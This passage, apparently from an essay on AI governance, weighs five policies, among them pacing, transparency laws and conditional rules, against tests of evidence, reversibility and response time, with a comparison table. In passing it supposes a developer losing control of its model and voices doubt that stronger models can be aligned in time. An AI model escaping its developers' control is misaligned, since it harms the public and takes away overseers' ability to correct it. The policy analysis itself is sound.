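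Under Kapoor and Narayanan's more general test, a policy needs a stronger justification if it restricts people because of harms that have not yet happened, burdens people who would not be responsible for those harms, or bypasses the normal process of government. A pacing law would clearly meet the first condition. Whether it met the second would depend on the danger, because a developer is responsible if it loses control of its model, but not if a criminal misuses it. An act of Congress would not bypass the normal process, but an emergency order might.

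Some people think pacing of this kind is too weak. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei gives little argument for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If nobody knows how to align a much stronger model, a few extra months may not be enough to find out.

### Three tests for the five policies

A policy that keeps the benefits of waiting should produce evidence and be easy to reverse. To address the worry about lead times as well, it should also shorten the time needed to respond. In the table, a policy counts as reversible if a government could drop it without lasting damage. Pacing is the least reversible policy if a rival takes the lead during the delay, because the slower country can repeal its rule but may not be able to catch up.

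| Policy | Does it produce evidence? | Can governments reverse it? | Does it shorten the time to respond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity first | Yes, if officials have access to models | Mostly, though agencies resist losing their powers | Yes, because trained staff are already in place |
| Transparency laws | Yes, though developers write most of it and may not have to report near misses | Yes, easily | Partly; warnings come sooner, but officials gain no power to stop a model |
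| Conditional rules | Some, from the tests that check the condition | Yes before the condition applies, less easily afterwards | Yes, if the trigger works, because legislators have already agreed on the duty |
| Resilience | Mainly about weak defences, and little about models | There is little to reverse, but the money is gone | Partly; recovery is faster, but the main effect is to reduce the damage |
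| Pacing | Some, if evaluators use the extra time, though evidence from stronger models comes later | The rule yes, a lost lead perhaps not | No; it gives a slow response more time |
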